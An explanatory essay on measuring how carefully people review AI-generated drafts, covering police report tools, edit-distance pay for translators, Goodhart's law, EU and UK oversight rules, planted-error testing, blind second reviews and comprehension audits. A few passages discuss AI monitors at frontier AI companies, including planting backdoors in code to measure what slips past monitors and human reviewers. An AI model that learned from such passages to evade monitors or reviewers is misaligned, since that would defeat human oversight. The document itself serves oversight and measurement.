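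Axon compares Draft One's drafts with the reports officers submit, at least for some customers. According to its *FAQ* about the program, called Edit Analysis, a language model makes the comparison and summarises the changes with personal information removed. The program is meant to make the drafts more accurate, not to check whether officers are reviewing them. The FAQ gives no results, and no police department or independent researcher appears to have published a comparison of first drafts with final reports.

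According to FAS's memo, Boulder's department instead compared AI-generated reports with video footage in a monthly audit, and Oklahoma City's compared them with reports that officers had written themselves. Boulder's approach is more useful for finding errors that officers missed. But to calculate a catch rate, the department would also need the first drafts, to find the errors that officers had corrected.

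Adams et al. asked 92 supervisors to judge 80 reports from a randomised trial without telling them which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors couldn't identify the AI-assisted reports. They rated them as less accurate but approved them just as often, at about 22% in both groups. In a summary quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union, Adams says perceived accuracy fell from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile.

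If the AI-assisted reports were less accurate, neither the officers' editing nor the supervisors' approval removed the difference. But the evidence that they were less accurate is suggestive at best. The supervisors rated six qualities, including accuracy, and their ratings showed no overall difference in quality. The difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.038, but with six comparisons, one result that strong could easily be chance. All six estimates favoured the reports written without AI, which is less likely to be chance, though ratings of the same report tend to move together. The study compared only finished reports, so we can't tell whether the officers barely edited their drafts or edited them heavily without fixing what was wrong.

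### Translators paid by edit distance

Some translation agencies pay translators more when they make more changes to a machine translation. Their software compares each machine-translated sentence with the translator's final version and assigns it a price band based on how much changed. Phrase, a translation software company, offers an analysis that can support this pricing. It counts an unedited sentence as a 100% match, and changes lower the percentage. Agencies had already used similar bands for sentences reused from earlier translations.

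Paying translators by edit distance has some merit because it moves some of the risk of poor machine translation to the agency, which chose the system. If the agency instead pays a flat, discounted rate for post-editing, the translator loses money whenever the machine translation is poor.

When pay depends on the amount of editing, translators earn little for checking a sentence and finding it correct. Suppose an agency pays 2 cents a word for unchanged sentences, 6 cents for lightly edited ones and 10 cents for mostly rewritten ones. A translator who spends five minutes checking the name of an enzyme in a 20-word sentence, and finds that the machine translation is correct, earns 40 cents. If she skips the check and replaces "shows" with "demonstrates", she earns $1.20. On a job of 250 such sentences, making one unnecessary word change in each would raise her fee from $100 to $300.

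She could also earn $1.20 by restoring a "no" whose omission had reversed the meaning of the sentence. The agency would pay the same for every correction, regardless of its value.

Pay would also be uneven among honest translators. If it had been strictly proportional to edits, one of the Dutch translators who worked from plain text would have earned about nine times as much as another for the same medical abstracts. Price bands would narrow that gap, but the fee would still depend heavily on each translator's editing habits, and neither side would know the fee until the job was finished.

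The amount edited is also a poor guide to effort, so a fee based on it won't reliably match the work done. It is less clear how often translators pad their edits for money. Many may not, out of professional pride or because an agency that notices needless changes might stop sending them work.

A flat rate per word rewards translators for accepting the draft quickly, and an hourly rate rewards them for working slowly. But neither pays for an unnecessary edit, so the edit log is a somewhat better record of what the translator thought needed changing than under a scheme that pays for edits.

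### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. This idea is known as Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

For edit rates, the law predicts that an enforced minimum will not only lead to some cheating but also remove the one firm inference the edited share allowed, an upper limit on the catch rate. Once the software rejects every report below the minimum, officers have edited 100% of the drafts they file. The upper limit then rises to at least 100%, which rules nothing out, even if their checking hasn't improved.

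The minimum also makes it harder to spot an officer who signs every report unread, since those reports would otherwise show no edits. Under a 20% minimum, that officer can move a paragraph, file the report at 21%, and look the same in the log as a colleague who made real corrections. A department that kept its first drafts could check for this. If a large share of reports landed just above the minimum only after the rule came in, officers were probably editing just to meet it.

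Axon anticipates some evasion. Departments can block Draft One for certain kinds of incident, and the audit trail shows when an officer changes the incident type to get around a block. But the events listed for the audit trail don't include how much of a draft the officer changed, or whether the officer made the changes only after the software had refused the report.

Targets also make the edit rate a less reliable measure of the AI's quality. If an officer rewords eight correct sentences to reach a quota, a program like Edit Analysis may count them as eight errors in the draft. A translation agency that pays by edit distance has the same problem when it uses its edit logs to choose between two machine translation systems. Sorting the edits by type would remove some of this noise, but people who want credit for an edit have an incentive to make it look necessary.

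An advisory minimum should distort behaviour less, because an officer with a good draft can dismiss the pop-up. An officer who never reads the drafts can dismiss it too, which is better for anyone studying the log because the report is still recorded as unedited.

### What rules on human review ask for

Laws on human review generally don't set a minimum amount of editing. California's requires police officers to verify by signature that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Utah's SB 180, as EFF describes it, requires officers to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. Both laws rely on the officer's word, though in California a court can check it against the retained draft.

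Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more detailed about what oversight should make possible. Companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The article also mentions automation bias. Other articles require organisations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. None of these provisions sets a minimum number of edits or overrides. An organisation could comply with much of this on paper by documenting its training and its software's controls, without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

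Many drafting tools may fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks. Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include some kinds of policing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

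The ICO's *What is ADM?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Extra legal safeguards apply if such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation therefore can't avoid these safeguards by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

The ICO has objected to routine approval of AI output for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises earlier advice that reviewers should check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. The ICO's guidance on AI went further and recommended analysing how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject the system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as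 solely automated.

The second condition is important because frequent agreement may simply mean that the system is usually right. The ICO treats a high rate of agreement as a reason to ask for more evidence. Without the second condition, the advice would amount to a quota for disagreement, which reviewers could meet by overturning a few correct decisions every week.

In newer work on recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contrasts two applicants to the same employer. A hiring manager considers the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects the other with a click because of a low automated score. A person acted in both cases, but only the first involvement was meaningful. An edit log might not distinguish the two cases, since the manager could consider everything and still leave the score unchanged.

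The UK rules are still being worked out after a 2025 change in the law. The regulator, the ICO, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. Its accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations have been inconsistent about meaningful human involvement. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, a law firm summary, spot checks are not enough under the draft, and organisations are expected to keep records of the human involvement. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

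## How can scrutiny be measured more directly?

An organisation that wants to know whether people check its AI drafts can time their reviews, plant errors for them to find, have somebody repeat part of the work, or ask them to explain what they approved. All of these methods take more work than counting edits.

### Reading time and opened sources

Software can record when a reviewer opens a draft, when they approve it, and whether they open the patient's record, the body-camera footage or anything else the draft should agree with. These logs are easy to collect and useful for identifying reviews that can't have been real. Even at 600 words a minute, faster than most people can read with understanding, a 400-word police report takes 40 seconds to read, so an officer who signs one after six seconds hasn't read it through, unless they read it somewhere else first.

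A log of opened sources can put an upper limit on the catch rate. Suppose a nurse opens the treatment plan for 30% of the replies that mention a dose. If the plan is her only way of knowing the right dose, and she doesn't open it more often when the dose is wrong, she will recognise at most about 30% of the wrong doses. She may also catch some errors without the plan, because she remembers the patient or the dose is absurd, so rarely opening it is a reason to talk to her but doesn't prove she is careless.

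Opening the source is better evidence of scrutiny when a quick look is enough to settle the question. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked another AI's drafts by looking up one line of a company's statement at a time. With nine lookups, enough to cover every line, the reviewer caught every planted error. But the test involved no people, and a nurse who opens a 60-page record may look at the wrong page, or look at the right one without taking in the number.

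Long reading times are much weaker evidence about scrutiny than short ones. A slow reviewer may be thinking hard, fixing a bad draft or answering the phone, and all of these add to the time recorded as workload.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision. But a median can hide many skipped reviews. If a reviewer spends a minute on each of 51 drafts and one second on each of the other 49, the median is still a minute. The share of reviews too short for the reviewer to have read the draft is a better measure.

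When a problem is urgent, a slow response can be a sign of poor oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the total time it takes for an AI monitor to flag a problem in an AI agent's work and for staff to review and fix it. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A company that measures only this delay may encourage staff to clear flags without reading them, so it should also check for reviews that are too short.

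Staff who know they are being timed can leave a draft open while they do something else. Bodkin and colleagues list the frequency and duration of inspection as possible measures of attention, but recommend using such measures only to decide what to investigate.

### Planted errors

Planting errors in drafts gives a direct estimate of how often reviewers catch them, because whoever planted the errors knows where they are. Biro and colleagues did this with simulated patient messages, and the QE4PE team did it with translations. An organisation can do the same in everyday work by changing a dose, a name or a date in a few randomly chosen drafts and recording whether reviewers fix the error.

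If reviewers correct 24 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. With only 40 errors, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, a standard one for percentages) is wide, running from about 45% to 74%. If they correct 240 of 400, the interval narrows to between 55% and 65%.

The idea comes from radar. Military surveillance systems mixed artificial aircraft with real ones to keep operators alert, and the programmer Gerald Weinberg suggested in 1970 that software teams could plant bugs for the same purpose. Two years later, according to Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills of IBM used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones were left. If testers find the same share of both kinds, then

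total real errors = real errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors found)

McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, gives an example in which testers find 31 of 50 planted bugs and 600 real ones. The estimated total is 600 × 50/31, or about 970 real bugs, so about 370 remain. McConnell calls this a rough idea, and the margin of error is wide. The 95% interval for 31 out of 50 is about 48% to 74%, which puts the total anywhere from about 810 to 1,250.

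The formula also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Pfleeger suggests modelling them on the faults found in similar past projects, but points out that even similar-looking projects may differ. Old records also contain only the errors somebody noticed, so a hospital that bases its planted errors on past corrections will tend to plant errors that are easy to find.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a backdoor in the code, and report the share that gets past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Outside researchers have tested some companies' monitors in a similar way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. A company should report the human catch rate separately. If the monitors catch 95% of the flaws and the reviewers catch a fifth of the rest, only 4% get through, even though the reviewers caught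 just 1% of the total.

### Fake weapons at the airport

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Their X-ray machines project stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer presses the alarm button. The machine then shows whether the threat was a projection.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The machines were set to project a threat onto 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through security, and its officers found the items in 79% of the 1,184 covert tests the team analysed. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing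 a covert test.

This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real skill. But officers detected a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so a reviewer who catches 90% of the planted errors probably catches less than 90% of the real ones.

The airport also needed a lot of tests to tell one officer from another. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the officer. More tests help according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

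new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

where k is the number of times longer the new test is. Doubling 100 tests to 200 raises the reliability from 0.7 to 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. Reaching 0.9 takes nearly 400.

Scores became less reliable as they rose, because officers who score near 100% are hard to tell apart. By the last half-year, the airport would have needed 189 tests per officer for a reliability of 0.7 and 728 for 0.9, and no officer had taken that many. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the stored pictures. They advise replacing the easiest pictures when the average score approaches 90%.

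Some projected threats are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 images. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. An officer could learn to look for the flaws and score well without getting better at finding weapons.

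The same could happen with text. If every error a clinic plants is a dose ten times too high, reviewers will learn to check for an extra zero. The clinic needs to vary the planted errors and include omissions, for example by deleting the advice to seek urgent care from a good draft. Draft One's absurd sentences are among the easiest planted errors to catch.

Planting errors can also make reviewers more vigilant because they encounter errors more often, which is one reason airports use planting. The catch rate may therefore be higher in a month of heavy planting than in a month without any.

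### Consent and safeguards

Analysts at Houston's crime laboratory have worked under this kind of testing without spotting most of the tests. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the laboratory's quality staff submitted 973 invented cases among the real ones between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time and recognised 51 as tests. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's. One firearms examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

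The analysts knew about the programme but not which cases were tests. Anyone who correctly identified a test and explained how they spotted it got a Starbucks gift card, while anyone who guessed wrong paid a dollar. The reward helped the quality staff make more realistic tests, but it also made analysts unusually alert to the programme. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised tests than on announced ones, so some secrecy seems necessary.

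The laboratory counted all 901 completed cases as satisfactory, including one in which a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing and made that processing impossible. An organisation should therefore decide exactly what counts as catching an error before planting it.

A fair arrangement for AI drafts would tell reviewers roughly how many planted errors to expect, who will see the results and whether those results can affect anyone's job. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a similar exercise, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as one option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. Patients haven't agreed to receive planted errors, so the clinic must make sure that none reaches them.

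The safest way to plant errors is to put them only in copies of closed cases, which the software can't send to anyone. Reviewers may recognise an old case by its date, so the copies need new dates and names. If the clinic plants errors in live drafts instead, the software should hold the reply when the reviewer clicks "send", reveal the error and make the reviewer approve a clean version. If it can't confirm that the error is gone, it should send nothing. The clinic also has to disable copying, because a reviewer could otherwise paste the faulty draft into another program and send it from there.

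McConnell warns that software teams commonly forget to remove planted bugs, or introduce new bugs while removing them. He recommends planting each bug by adding only one or two lines, which are easy to delete.

A safeguard can also fail by letting staff mistake a test for a real problem. At Atlanta's airport in April 2006, an officer spotted a suspicious device in an X-ray image. The software should have displayed "This is a test" after a short delay, but didn't (Schneier, 2006, *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*). Officers searched the bags on the belt, found nothing and evacuated the airport. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Glitch Blamed in Airport Bomb Scare* reports that the checkpoints stayed shut for two hours. In a clinic, a nurse who finds a planted overdose might phone the patient or the pharmacy before the software reveals the test, so the message needs to appear as soon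 as she corrects the dose.

### A blind second review

Real errors make a more realistic test than planted ones, but somebody has to find them. In a blind second review, another qualified person uses the same sources to list every consequential error in the original AI draft, without seeing what the first reviewer did. A third person then compares the list with the final version and settles any disagreements.

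The clinic has to draw the drafts at random and include those the first reviewer sent unedited, since these will contain some of the missed errors.

Suppose the second reviewer finds 30 errors in 200 drafts, at most one per draft, and the first reviewer had corrected 18 of them. The first reviewer had also corrected 7 real errors that the second reviewer missed.

catch rate = errors both reviewers found ÷ errors the second reviewer found = 18/30 = 60%

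The second reviewer's catch rate is 18/25, or 72%. The estimated total is 25 × 30/18, or about 42 errors. Together the reviewers found 37, so they probably both missed about 5. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of wild animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many they catch again. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* applies this method to software inspections.

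The comparison also gives the rate of needless edits. If neither reviewer found an error in 163 of the drafts, and the first reviewer changed 55 of those anyway, the rate is 55/163, or 34%. Most of these edits will be harmless matters of preference, but the third person should note any that made correct text wrong.

The calculated catch rate is wrong when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. For example, 100 drafts might each contain one error. Sixty are wrong facts, and each reviewer catches 90% of those. Forty are omissions, and each reviewer catches only 10%.

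| | True figure | Estimate from the two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 100 | 69 |
| First reviewer's catch rate | 58% | 84% |
| Errors both reviewers missed | 33 | 2 |

Omissions are the most likely cause of this problem. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI-drafted legal documents, points out that nothing in a draft shows what is missing from it, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't guarantee that one of them will notice an omission, though people may have different blind spots.

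One remedy is to have the second reviewer write their own answer to some of the messages before seeing the AI's draft. This takes a lot of time, but it helps keep the draft from influencing them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends something similar for first reviewers, who would record their own judgement before seeing the machine's.

Keeping a second review independent of the first can reveal disagreements. At a laboratory in Houston, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions. The laboratory hid them in 40 completed cases, and the two examiners reached different conclusions in 8. They resolved all 8 by discussing the evidence. A second examiner who had seen the notes might never have raised these disagreements, although a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either examiner had made a mistake.

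Second reviews mainly require skilled people's time, which tempts organisations to set quotas. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) warns that if managers judge software inspections by a minimum number of defects, inspectors may be tempted to find just enough to pass. For the same reason, a clinic shouldn't expect its second reviewers to find a fixed number of errors.

### Comprehension audits

A reviewer of AI-written research may have approved thousands of lines of code and dozens of experiments, far too much for anyone to repeat. Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, test whether the people responsible understand the work. Independent auditors choose and study a contribution, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, then question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those questioned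 can use software to find and display their work, but they can't use AI to analyse it or produce answers. They get little notice, so they can't cram.

The required depth of understanding depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process and decisions behind it |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
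| Limited | The AI model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, which no one is expected to explain beyond what the industry knows |

For each important aspect of the work, at least one person in the room must be able to answer questions about it, but nobody has to understand every aspect. The auditors look for evidence that the person who answers already understood that aspect when the team approved the work.

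The grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back earlier releases. Teams can appeal. The grades aren't supposed to hurt individuals' performance reviews, since people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to cheat.

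Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits a company needs to find at least one failure. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Even 17 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 16%.

No one has tested the scheme in a real company, and Bodkin and colleagues' worked examples are fictional. They propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's staff time. They admit that if the pilot found few gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at finding gaps.

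The audits don't measure what share of errors reviewers catch, since an engineer could explain a design perfectly and still have missed a wrong line in it. But someone who can't explain what a program should do is unlikely to notice when it does something else, and neither edits nor reading times would reveal that lack of understanding. A full audit would be excessive for a 40-word message to a patient, though a supervisor could ask a nurse why she approved a particular dose.

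### A monitoring plan for 10,000 drafts a month

Suppose a group of clinics sends 10,000 drafts a month to 50 reviewers, assigned at random, so that each gets about 200. It could spend its checking time like this:

| Check | Amount per month | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and timing logs | All 10,000 drafts | 5 hours |
| Blind second review | 400 drafts, 4 minutes each | 27 hours |
| Second reviewer writes a reply before seeing the draft | 40 of those 400, 6 extra minutes each | 4 hours |
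| Planted errors | 100 extra drafts from closed cases, 12 minutes each | 20 hours |
| Reviewer explains a reply sent that day, without AI | 20 replies, 10 minutes for two people | 7 hours |

The total is 63 hours, or about 23 seconds per draft. These figures are guesses, and planting the errors may take longer. Hundl and colleagues think a programme like Houston's, which aimed for about 70 test cases a month, needs at least two full-time staff, though faking a blood sample is harder than changing a dose on a screen. Even 23 seconds per draft matters if the drafts save little time.

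The clinics use the logs to decide which drafts the second reviewers check. This month, reviewers edited 4,000 drafts, discarded 1,000 and sent 5,000 unedited. They sent 1,000 of the unedited drafts within five seconds, which is too little time to read 50 words properly. The clinics draw 100 drafts at random from each group and don't tell the second reviewers which group a draft belongs to.

| Group | Drafts | Faulty, out of 100 sampled | Of those, corrected | Estimated faulty | Estimated corrected |
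|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, sent within five seconds | 1,000 | 8 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Other unedited | 4,000 | 3 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Edited | 4,000 | 12 | 9 | 480 | 360 |
| Discarded | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **43** | **29** | **880** | **560** |

The clinics have to scale each group up to its full size, because the sample contains far more of the hurried and discarded drafts than a normal day does. This gives an estimated catch rate of 560/880, or 64%, with about 320 faulty replies sent out. Dividing the unscaled counts, 29 by 43, would give 67%. If the clinics had checked only edited drafts, they would have calculated 75% and missed 200 of the 320 faulty replies.

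One month isn't enough to judge by, since the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 81%. The hurried drafts had more errors left in them than the other unedited ones, but 8 against 3 could easily be chance, so it makes sense to sample more of them next month.

The planted errors provide a second estimate. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, the interval is 50% to 69%, which agrees well with the second reviews. If they catch 90, the planted errors are probably too easy. If they catch only 30, the planted errors might be unusually hard, or the two sets of reviewers might be missing the same real errors. The 40 replies that reviewers wrote before seeing the draft could help show which explanation is right.

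None of this is enough to rank individual reviewers. Each one sees about two planted errors a month, and would need over four years to reach the 100 that gave airports a first indication. But the edit log can still identify an extreme case. Based on the second reviews, an estimated 8.8% of drafts are faulty, with a low end of about 5.8%. A reviewer who changes or discards only 3% of their drafts, month after month, therefore catches at most about half of the faulty ones. A supervisor should look at that person's unedited drafts before deciding why.

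Second reviewers should check a reply within a day of it being sent, so the clinic can contact the patient if they find a dangerous error. The clinics should also record errors that surface later through complaints or follow-up visits. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends tracking AI companies' defects by severity and by whether staff found them during review, after review or after release. Such records arrive too late to prevent harm, but they can reveal a kind of error that neither the reviewers nor the people planting errors thought of.

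The clinics should decide in advance what result would make them act. Suppose they want a catch rate of at least 75%. If three months of second reviews all give results like this one, the combined interval will be about 54% to 74%, entirely below the target. They could then give each reviewer fewer drafts, or display the treatment plan beside every reply that mentions a dose. They could also stop using AI drafts for medication questions until the catch rate improves.
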